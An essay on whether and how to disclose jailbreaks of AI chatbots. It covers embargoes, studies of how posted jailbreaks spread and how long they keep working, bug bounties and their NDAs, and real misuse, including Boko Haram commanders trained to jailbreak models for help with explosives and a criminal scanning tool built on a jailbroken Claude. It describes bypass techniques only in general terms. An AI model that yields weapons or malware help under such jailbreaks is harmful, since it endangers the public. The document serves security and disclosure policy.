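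Coordinated disclosure suits a jailbreak that can be fixed. The embargo should last until the developer has retrained its classifier, somebody else has tested it with new variants, and the other affected developers have had time to do the same. The finder can then publish a description of the method and how often it worked before and after the fix. Whether to include working prompts depends on the harm they could cause, because some attacks may still work after the fix. In the *Rapid Response* experiment, about one in sixteen of the altered attacks that had previously succeeded still worked against the best defence. That rate is tolerable for attacks that make a model swear, but not for those that elicit help with nerve agents.

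Once a weakness is fixed, its full details can be published, as with a patched software flaw. Anthropic did this with the programming mistake that let its model keep writing. It also described two classes of attack on its older classifiers, with simplified examples, in the paper that introduced their replacement. That fix was only partial, since reading questions and answers together roughly halved the rate of serious jailbreaks. Few weaknesses in language models have been repaired as completely as the programming mistake, so full publication will seldom be the right rule for a dangerous jailbreak.

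### Models that people can download

None of these fixes reaches a copy of an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer, and that person can leave out a separate classifier. FAR.AI's testers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of their harmful test requests and the sample answers for grading. They used other open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused.

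Companies that offer an open-weight model as an online service, however, can place a classifier in front of it, as Peng and colleagues did with models from Meta and Mistral, and retrain the classifier when a report arrives. The finder should therefore tell the main hosting companies as well as the developer, and base the length of the embargo on how long the hosts need to respond.

Before publishing, finders should also check whether the jailbreak works on closed models. If it does, the embargo has to give the developers of those models time to respond too, and a closed model's more dangerous capabilities may justify keeping the prompt private after the open model's hosts have finished their fixes.

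## Whether posted jailbreaks are copied and cause harm

Even a jailbreak that nobody can fix may do little damage. For a public post to lead to harm, somebody has to copy the method and get it to work. The model's answer then has to be good enough to act on and contain something they couldn't easily have got elsewhere. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

### Copying in ChatGPT's first year

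Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, from 803 accounts. Most of the accounts (632) shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The busiest posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, adapting them as new models came out.

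To trace copying, the team grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and on average two accounts shared each of these small families in two places over 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. The researchers think people shared and modified the jailbreaks that worked and soon dropped the others.

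New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. They saw publicity as a threat to the jailbreak, which gives some support to the view that posting a method helps get it blocked.

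These figures count people who shared jailbreaks, not people who used them. Someone who copies a prompt from Reddit and pastes it into ChatGPT leaves no trace on Reddit. OpenAI could look for the prompt in its own records, but outsiders can't. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) thought real user traffic would be the most accurate way to test jailbreak detectors, but privacy restrictions kept them from using it. They instead simulated each jailbreak's spread from users' votes on a website that listed jailbreaks. Votes are a reasonable guide to which jailbreaks were popular, but not to how many people used them or for what.

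### How long the copies worked

Shen's team tried 55 jailbreak prompts from the larger families on three versions of GPT-3.5. The prompts succeeded 69 per cent of the time on the March 2023 version, 67 per cent on the June version and 10 per cent on the November version, so a jailbreak posted that spring probably worked for months.

The averages need care because the test questions included requests for legal and financial advice, and the March version answered 41 per cent of all the questions without any jailbreak. The jailbreak prompts made a much bigger difference on questions about illegal activity, raising the share answered from 5 to 52 per cent. The November version was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak than without one. It refused even to add one and one when the sum came with an old jailbreak, so OpenAI had probably found a way to recognise the prompts.

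Recognised prompts could still work if they were reworded. When Shen and colleagues changed up to a tenth of the words in the most effective prompt, its success rate rose from 48 to 86 per cent. Three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80 per cent of the time unchanged, perhaps because they had attracted less attention.

Posted jailbreaks changed slowly, however, which helps defenders. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023. It missed 0.2 per cent of attacks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own judgements, with no further human labelling, it missed about 0.3 per cent over the whole period. They assumed that attackers weren't trying to beat the detector, so the results apply mostly to people who copy jailbreaks they find.

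More recent evidence comes from 0DIN, the company that pays for jailbreaks. It runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model, and reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. All 11 existed before Fable 5 was released, so a jailbreak posted for one model may still work on its successor. The decline is less certain, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Nobody outside the company is known to have checked its figures, and it doesn't say how large the catalogue is or how dangerous the answers were.

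### Jailbreaks for sale

Some people now sell jailbreaks. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes 2026 research by Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across social platforms. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios found that people come across jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They use X to promote them and to direct people to the other sites, though Aliapoulios said this last point was more his interpretation than a result from the data. IT Brew gives no figures for sellers, buyers or prices.

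Other security companies report similar activity. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, describes jailbreaks circulating on forums, GitHub and Telegram between July 2025 and July 2026. She says the early ones were mostly unverified and often failed. ZeroFox, in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), found people offering jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 on Telegram, but calls them "alleged". Someone who advertises a jailbreak may lack buyers, a working jailbreak, or both.

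If people do pay, that would suggest free public jailbreaks don't meet their needs. Developers may block the public ones too quickly, or buyers may want somebody else to do the technical work. The second explanation fits the most detailed case, which comes from *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026). Maor works for the security company Cato Networks, which followed a user called Trim on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. On 13 March 2026, Trim posted a free tutorial on getting Claude Opus to write malware, saying he wanted to build a reputation. At least one other user replied in technical detail that the methods worked. On 21 June, Trim announced a tool that scans websites for weaknesses and uses Claude Opus 4.8 as one of its components.

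This shows how a jailbreak can reach people who could never have used the tutorial, since a customer would only have to enter a web address and wait for the report. But the tool also contains 14 conventional scanning programs, and Maor doesn't separate what Claude adds from what those programs would find without it. Nor does he show that anyone has bought the tool or used it in an attack. He calls it commercially deployed, but Trim was offering free access to the first 50 testers and still looking for partners to help him make money from it.

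Trim's case is also weak evidence about the effect of public posts by researchers. He says he depended on these methods for his income, so he already had them, and he wrote the tutorial for other criminals. The case is more relevant to whether criminals have substitutes when a jailbreak is blocked. He recommended several other models for when Claude refused, including an open-weight one with its safeguards removed, so his readers could use those if Anthropic blocked the methods.

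### How good a jailbroken answer is

A jailbroken model may answer a dangerous question badly. Few people can judge whether instructions for a bomb would work, and those who can shouldn't test them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore used harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku already tended to refuse questions about subjects such as bombs, so they reworded school mathematics problems to be about those subjects. They then jailbroke the models and checked whether the answers were correct.

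The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model agrees to answer. If a model normally gets 80 per cent of questions right but only 60 per cent when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax, which is the relative drop in accuracy, is 25 per cent.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks and found that the most damaging reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 per cent, while the least damaging had almost no effect on it. Jailbreaks that got past the safeguards about equally often could differ greatly in how much they damaged the answers. A screenshot of a model answering a forbidden question is therefore poor evidence that the answer would help anyone.

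Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice biology tests. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug bounty hunters and government testers, so they were closer to what a serious attacker would use than the usual academic examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy. The much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent at its highest thinking effort, and even when jailbroken it beat a Sonnet 4.5 that had not been jailbroken on every test. The team advises developers not to assume that a jailbreak will spoil the answers.

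Multiple-choice tests probably understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance on real projects. The drop was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 was given a longer task, jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 per cent on average. An attacker trying to make a weapon would need help with that kind of longer task.

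A jailbreak can also get past a safety classifier but make the model's answers worse. The Anthropic team tried each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology requests, and its current classifier blocked most of them nearly every time. One jailbreak evaded the classifier on 84 per cent of requests to two of the three models tested, but reduced their accuracy by 10 to 14 per cent. A few others evaded it on 52 to 92 per cent of requests, but reduced accuracy by about a third. Most jailbreaks in circulation may therefore be useless for developing weapons with the best-defended models. Only AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded the classifier on nearly all requests (92 to 100 per cent) while reducing accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Producing such an attack takes an automated search, which requires more skill than copying a prompt from X, though whoever ran the search could post the results for others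 to use.

### Boko Haram's trained users

The most serious account of misuse concerns Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her finding that both of the group's main factions had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to help design explosives, repair weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Each faction had a specialist unit that put questions to the models and passed the answers to commanders.

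The models sometimes refused, but the former members described this as manageable. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State had visited the camps to train selected commanders, and taught them to jailbreak the models. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Trained users could ask the trainers for help when a model refused, and they switched accounts when a company blocked one.

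This is good evidence that terrorists use jailbreaks and believe jailbreaks help them. Former members described more powerful explosives, and learning to attack with smaller, better-coordinated units after losing 60 of 200 fighters in one assault. But Juelich relied on what they remembered and chose to tell her. HSToday notes that she did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. Some requests were also for general information that a chatbot might give anyone.

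The evidence may also be out of date. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although HSToday dates the training sessions to between 2023 and 2025. Either way, most of what they described happened before developers had introduced their strongest safeguards, and Juelich did not test whether the methods would still work.

HSToday does not indicate where the trainers got their methods, which is the important question for disclosure. They may have copied them from public posts, bought them or worked them out themselves. If they copied them, public posting contributed to a terrorist group's training. Otherwise, private reporting by researchers would have made no difference unless someone had reported the same methods and the developers had blocked them. In any case, a group with trainers, spare accounts and people on call for technical help depends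 much less on public posts than someone working alone.

### What a jailbreak adds

*Guardrails Under Test* reports that about a third of AI models' answers to requests for help with terrorist activities gave real help beyond what a competent person could find on the web in a similar time. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of technology, ran the test to check the common claim that the danger is exaggerated because the information is on the internet anyway. It asked 27 models for help, graded nearly 2,500 answers, and used an automated search to gather what a person could find. Fifteen models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than the public sources, and nine gave accurate, practical instructions.

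A search engine is therefore not an adequate substitute for a model that complies. But the testers used no jailbreaks and asked each question only once, even when a model refused. Someone who wanted the same help could have got much of it by trying different models until one complied. The sample also included two models with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

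For someone deciding whether to post a jailbreak, these results make it more likely that the answers are worth having, but less likely that anyone needs that particular jailbreak to get them. A jailbreak adds most to what an attacker can do when it unlocks a closed model that is much more capable than any they can already use freely.

Comparing whole models can still hide differences in how useful their answers are and which requests they refuse. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, and they ranged from small to large, so a high compliance rate doesn't mean high-quality help. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about topics such as operational security. A jailbreak would therefore give more extra help to a bomb-maker than to someone trying to hide from the police.

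*Guardrails Under Test* also mentions more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI acted as an operational assistant. These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not how many attackers needed a jailbreak or whether the chatbot changed the outcome.

### Whether other people already have it

Posting a jailbreak gives attackers nothing if they already have it. In April 2026, people on oss-security, a mailing list about flaws in open-source software, debated a version of this argument for software bugs that researchers find with language models.

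Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for several large projects, was receiving so many that he was tempted to assume anyone could find the same bugs and to give up on embargoes. Bachmeyer (2026) agreed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, arguing that such bugs "should be considered already publicly known" because a model that can find a bug for a well-meaning researcher can also find it for a criminal.

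Stanley (2026), replying in the same discussion, relayed the objection that models are slow and expensive to run, so saying that anyone could find a bug with one is like saying that anyone could find any bug given enough time and money. He decided to keep using embargoes of up to 90 days when necessary and to discourage his colleagues from using them otherwise. He also saw an advantage in publishing reports immediately, because more people could help write the fix. That advantage doesn't apply to closed AI models, which only their developers can fix.

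Bachmeyer's presumption works for some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 so cheaply that it is sensible to assume anyone who wants one can get one. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a jailbreak for either model might not be rediscovered for some time. This difference is a reason to judge the likelihood of rediscovery case by case. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks includes a score for how easily others could discover one.

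An attacker can also use a different jailbreak that does the same job. If 0DIN's claim is right, its testers had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 on the first day. A twelfth would have been of little use to them, but it could still have been valuable to someone with no contacts and no jailbreaking skill.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula brings these questions together:

extra misuse = new users per day × days until the fix × share who gain uplift

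The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a post brings a jailbreak to 40 new users a day, and one in 200 of them gets dangerous help that they couldn't have found elsewhere. That is one person every five days. If the developer takes three days to fix the jailbreak, 0.6 people on average get such help because of the post. If the fix takes 90 days, 18 people do, and if the developer never fixes it, 73 do in the first year.

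Suppose a stranger would have found the same jailbreak and posted it on day 30, regardless of what the first finder did. In that case, the first post causes only misuse that happens before day 30.

| Time until the fix | People who gain uplift, if nobody else posts it | If a stranger would have posted it on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 90 days | 18 | 6 |
| No fix, first year | 73 | 6 |

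Rediscovery makes no difference when a jailbreak is fixed quickly, because the next person finds it after the fix. When the fix is slow or never comes, rediscovery greatly reduces the harm that the first finder causes by posting. The harder a jailbreak is to fix, the more the decision to post it depends on how soon someone else will publish it.

The 73 is probably too high for a typical jailbreak, since most families in Shen's data died out quickly. If interest lasted only 42 days, the average for the small families, the figure would be 8.4. The formula also gives all uplift the same weight. An extra 0.6 users would hardly matter if the jailbreak helped people write convincing scam emails, since many already have such help, but 0.6 might be far too many if it helped with a nerve agent.

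The most important number here is the share of users who gain uplift, meaning that they copy a posted jailbreak, want to do harm and get help they couldn't have found elsewhere. None of the studies of copying measured it. Shen's team counted the people who shared jailbreaks, and the Anthropic team measured how good the answers were. Developers could estimate part of this share by searching their records for a jailbreak before and after somebody posts it, and they could publish the totals. They would still have to guess what users intended and what other help was available to them.

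The table also assumes that a public post doesn't change how fast the developer works. Suppose a criminal has already found the jailbreak and is quietly selling it to two people a day, and one in 20 buyers gains uplift. If the finder reports it privately and the fix takes 90 days, nine buyers gain uplift in the meantime. If a public post would get it fixed in three days, the total falls to 0.9, including people who read the post. But if the fix takes 90 days either way, posting raises the total from nine to 27.

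## Whether developers act on private reports or only under publicity

A public post can reduce misuse only if it makes the developer fix the jailbreak much sooner than a private report would have. Posters expect a faster fix because a company can ignore a private report with few consequences. Many people who favour private reporting think the main problem is that researchers have no proper way to reach developers. When Anthropic began testing a scheme to pay people who find jailbreaks in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Two of the leading developers now have such schemes, but they pay only for a small class of jailbreaks.

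### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks through its Bio Bounty, which changed from a temporary contest to a permanent programme on 9 July (OpenAI, 2026). It offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a specified biosafety test on GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, but the program excludes jailbreaks. It covers agents that hostile text can hijack at least half the time, leaks of the company's own information, and ways around account bans. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy, but it doesn't want jailbreaks that make a model rude or produce facts anyone could find with a search engine. *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at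 $7,500. People can report other jailbreaks through an unpaid feedback form.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, again only in biology and only to people who apply and sign an NDA. Accepted applicants get a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the company's latest model with the classifiers switched on. Anthropic's bounty for software flaws excludes jailbreaks, but anyone can email them to the company. Since the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic has also taken reports of cyber jailbreaks without an NDA.

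In October 2025, Google started a bounty for AI flaws that excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* directs people to report concerns about a model's answers through a separate route, which in practice means the feedback buttons. The table relies on Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are campaigning for better channels, for its information on Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

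| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted? | Harms | Who may apply | Payment | NDA | May the finder publish or tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal only | Biology | Anyone, but OpenAI selects | $50,000 | Yes | Not publicly; other developers unclear |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | No, with rare exceptions | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, feedback form | Yes | Any | Anyone | None | None stated | Unclear |
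| Anthropic, model-safety bounty | Universal only | Biology | Anyone, but Anthropic selects | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Yes, on Fable 5 | Cyber | Anyone | None | No | Yes to both, after agreeing the publication date |
| Anthropic, email address | Yes | Any | Anyone | None stated | None stated | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, feedback buttons | Single answers, not methods | Any | Any user | None | None stated | Not stated |
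| Meta | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI, email address | Yes | Any | Anyone | None stated | None stated | Not stated |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two paid programmes as covering CBRN weapons, but the programmes' current terms mention only biology. OpenAI's 2025 contest for GPT-5 used ten questions on biology and chemistry. By April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* used five, all on biology. Ana, the chemist in the clearing-house example, would have no paid programme to apply to if her jailbreak produced help only with nerve agents.

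The two also write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak. That is slightly too strong, because anyone can use OpenAI's form or Anthropic's email address. But neither company explains how it handles those reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports under its software bounty within three business days, but makes no separate promise for emailed jailbreaks.

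OpenAI and Google have explained why they treat jailbreaks differently from software bugs. OpenAI says that problems with a model's behaviour aren't separate bugs that developers can fix directly, and that addressing them often takes substantial research. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who typed it, and suggests that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks. It also says that the company can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters when only the first finder gets paid.

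These are fair reasons not to pay for every prompt. If the homework helper's maker paid $100 for each wording that made it swear, pupils would keep finding new ones and the payments would never end. But these reasons don't justify refusing a description of a method, and the point about sessions overlooks people outside the conversation who could be injured by a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided endless payments by rewarding only universal jailbreaks that pass a fixed test.

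Rewards for jailbreaks are still modest compared with those for software flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for a software flaw to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times what it pays for a universal biology jailbreak.

### What an NDA takes away

Someone with a jailbreak can post it, report it to every developer it affects, or keep quiet, but once they sign an NDA, they can only report it to one company or keep quiet.

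Participants in Anthropic's bounty may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one it has already fixed. They also can't discuss the test questions, the safeguards or the other participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish anything they submit, indefinitely. Pliny had objected to a similar imbalance in the February 2025 challenge. OpenAI's terms put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under the NDA.

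Some of this secrecy is justified. A participant who published early would give attackers a working method before the developer could block it. If the test questions leaked, people could tailor jailbreaks to them, and attackers would learn what the developer considers most dangerous. The prompt may have to stay secret even after a fix, but the public could still learn that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took.

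Signing the NDA also removes the finder's leverage. Project Zero can tell a vendor that it will publish in 90 days, so a vendor that does nothing will have to explain its inaction to customers. A bounty participant who signs can't set such a deadline. If OpenAI decides that the jailbreak doesn't qualify, the participant remains bound by the NDA and may receive nothing. Someone who thinks they have a one-in-ten chance of winning the $50,000 is giving up the right to publish for an expected $5,000. A hobbyist might accept that, but an academic who needs publications probably wouldn't.

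Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, sees no reason to accept an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", particularly if payment is uncertain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her in support of their proposal. Moussouris runs Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling reports of flaws, so she has a professional interest in how companies design these programmes. Willison reproduces an account in which Anthropic, during the Fable 5 dispute, showed her the White House's report on the jailbreak to get her opinion, and she said that the company wasn't paying her.

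Users of the technology forum Hacker News were also largely critical of the GPT-5.5 biology bounty. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, they objected that the NDA silenced participants, that nobody could appeal against a rejection, and that people outside the programme still had no responsible way to report. One commenter was interested in the work but thought an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask". These commenters aren't a sample of the people who can break GPT-5.5, so their reaction doesn't show how many skilled testers stayed away. OpenAI could disclose how many people it invited and how many declined to sign the NDA.

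Eleven weeks after opening applications, OpenAI doubled the reward and made the bounty permanent, but kept the NDA. It may have been responding to the criticism, or it may have wanted the same testers to continue with GPT-5.6.

Outsiders can also give private notice on their own terms. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to warning developers about universal jailbreaks before it publishes. It keeps more freedom to publish most other flaws in a model's behaviour, partly to give developers an incentive to fix them. An evaluator that depends on a developer for early access is less able to insist on such terms.

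### What happened to reports

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

xAI may still have read the report. A developer can block a method without telling the finder, and only a retest would show whether it had. FAR.AI later found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 very easily, which suggests that xAI hadn't made jailbreaks in general a priority but doesn't show what happened to Barton-Cooper's. He and Gleave have an obvious interest in showing that the present system fails, since they want a clearing house to replace it, but the story is specific enough for xAI to deny if it is wrong.

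Researchers with good contacts at AI developers have more success with private reports. Gleave says that the developers FAR.AI works with listen to it, but they dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a particular finding. To get attention for some jailbreaks, he and Barton-Cooper have had to contact staff they knew personally, and most researchers don't have such contacts.

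Ordinary users have made a similar complaint about OpenAI. In an undated discussion on the company's forum, *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, one user says that people who send a detailed report through the feedback form will probably hear nothing. The user suggests standard replies, such as "duplicate" or "already resolved", which would take little effort once somebody had reviewed the report. Another user points out that many faults have no simple fix, and that a model may produce an answer once and never again. That explains why a report might not lead to a fix, but a company could still confirm that it received the report.

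Reports of software flaws can go more smoothly at the same company. Researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code repository. They reported the flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty, and the company fixed them, according to Rai in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*. OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly because its own secrets were at risk. It also had specific faults to repair and a programme with staff whose job was to receive such reports. The case therefore doesn't settle whether jailbreak reports are handled more slowly because companies care less about them or because they are harder to deal with.

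OpenAI blocked the universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reported in GPT-5.6 Sol. But the institute is a government body with access before release, so its experience is a poor guide to how a company would treat a report from a stranger.

### Legal risk and account bans

Anyone looking for a jailbreak has to ask for answers the developer forbids. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that this breaks the developer's usage policies, so a person who reports a jailbreak also admits to breaking the rules. The developer could close their account or, in principle, sue them.

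In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to extend safe harbour to researchers who follow disclosure rules, and to protect them against account suspensions. Because a company can't easily tell from prompts alone whether a user is a researcher or a criminal, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, or that suspended users could get a fair appeal.

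Developers have partly adopted the legal protection. As of November 2025, OpenAI's security policy extended safe harbour to research on "model issues", its term for jailbreaks and other faults in a model's answers. Researchers had to follow the rest of the policy, which required them to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days of a report. If the confidentiality rule applied to jailbreaks as well as software flaws, a person who published without permission could lose the protection.

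Anthropic's position is less clear. Its security policy promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in good faith. But the policy places jailbreaks outside the programme, even though it invites people to report them by email, so a cautious lawyer might not want to rely on the promise. Anthropic also reserves the sole right to decide who has acted in good faith, and it excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions.

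Some of the policy's conditions fit software better than language models. Anthropic tells researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond what they need to prove it exists. For a software bug, opening one file that should be private may be enough. But to show that a jailbreak is universal, a researcher has to get harmful answers to many different questions, which could look like a violation of that rule.

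There has been less progress on account bans. Anthropic's safe harbour covers legal action but doesn't mention suspensions. People in its model-safety bounty avoid this problem by testing through separate access that Anthropic provides, but they have to sign the NDA to get it. For everyone else, posting under a pseudonym may feel safer than sending a signed report from the account that broke the rules.

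Anthropic promises in both its security policy and its separate responsible disclosure policy never to try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. That would help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, but the NDA for Anthropic's biology bounty does not include such reports among the disclosures it permits. A person who found a jailbreak that worked on both Claude and GPT-5.6 would therefore have more freedom to warn OpenAI if it could be used to steal a password than if it could be used to get help with a pathogen.

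### Whether liability makes silence safer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another reason why xAI might not have replied. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the record could later help people who sue them for negligence. If a jailbreak helped somebody poison a water supply, for example, the victims' lawyers could use as evidence an email, sent six months before the attack, in which a safety engineer agreed that the jailbreak was dangerous.

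Fear of liability gives staff a reason not to write down what they conclude about a report, but a weaker reason not to acknowledge it. The finder's email exists whether or not anyone answers it, and even an automated reply shows that it arrived. A court might also think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated and tried to fix the problem.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's support for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their models, as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 and retreated after a public backlash, while Anthropic had lobbied against it from the start. OpenAI's support is good evidence that it cares about liability, but not that liability affects how it handles reports. OpenAI invites reports of biology jailbreaks, which would create records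 that would be especially damaging in a lawsuit. Meta, which might also be sued over its models, doesn't accept jailbreak reports at all.

Companies may ignore reports for mundane reasons, such as having too few people to read them. A legal rule could still help. If courts counted a prompt response in a developer's favour, its lawyers would have a reason to want reports read.

### How publicity affects software patches

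There is better evidence from software on whether publicity pushes developers to act, because outsiders can see when a vendor releases a patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors fixed flaws with and without public disclosure. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

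If a vendor has a 1 per cent chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day, the patch will take 100 days on average. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5 per cent, the average falls to 40 days.

The flaws weren't disclosed or kept secret at random, so the published ones may have differed from the others in ways the records didn't capture, such as being easier to fix. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the study estimated. The study also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't disclosed, possibly because CERT/CC had better contacts with the vendors and analysed the flaws more carefully. If so, a trusted coordinator may get a faster response than a stranger who posts the same flaw.

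If posting a jailbreak gets it fixed two and a half times sooner, the post reduces total misuse only if it multiplies the daily number of people who gain uplift by less than two and a half. In the earlier invented example, a criminal was already selling the jailbreak, and a public post tripled that number from 0.1 to 0.3 a day. Cutting the time to a fix from 90 days to 36 would then leave 10.8 people with dangerous help, compared with nine under a private report. The post would do slightly more harm than good, despite speeding up the fix as intended.

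The threat of publicity can also prompt developers to act. Project Zero gave vendors a deadline to fix the flaws it reported, and they met it in nearly all cases. A finder who reports privately with a firm deadline may therefore get much of the benefit of publicity without giving attackers the method. The paid jailbreak programmes do not let their participants set such a deadline.

### How publicity affects jailbreak fixes

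Developers have sometimes acted after jailbreaks became public. OpenAI seems to have learned to recognise many of the prompts that spread in 2023, although it took months. Anthropic trained its classifiers against one of Pliny's published templates. Anthropic and OpenAI have also acted after private notice, taking measures against the UK AI Security Institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking before the institute published it.

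Developers have sometimes failed to act on private reports. OpenAI did not quickly fix the flaw Preamble reported, and vendors did not fix many of those Rehberger reported. Both cases involved prompt injection, which developers still can't reliably prevent, so publicity might not have produced a fix either.

Anthropic's rules provide a closer comparison, because the company treats two kinds of jailbreak differently. It requires an NDA for biology but lets finders of cyber jailbreaks publish once they have agreed a date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, since the cyber programme appeared soon after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The timing supports them, but Anthropic had other reasons to be more open about cyber jailbreaks. Security researchers expect to publish, and Anthropic argues that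 responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Few people would say the same about a method for culturing a pathogen. The pressure also came from a government that could take a product off the market, and a hobbyist posting on X has much less leverage.

Publicity can also affect a developer's priorities by raising a jailbreak's grade. Anthropic's draft scale adds together scores for uplift, breadth, the effort needed to turn the method into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public method gets the maximum for the last of these, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets zero. The same jailbreak can therefore receive a higher grade after somebody posts it. This is sensible, because a public jailbreak is more dangerous. But if staff deal with the highest grades first, finders who keep a jailbreak confidential will wait longer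 than those who post it. Anthropic can raise a grade at its discretion, for instance when no quick fix exists, and could do so to keep careful finders from being pushed down the queue.

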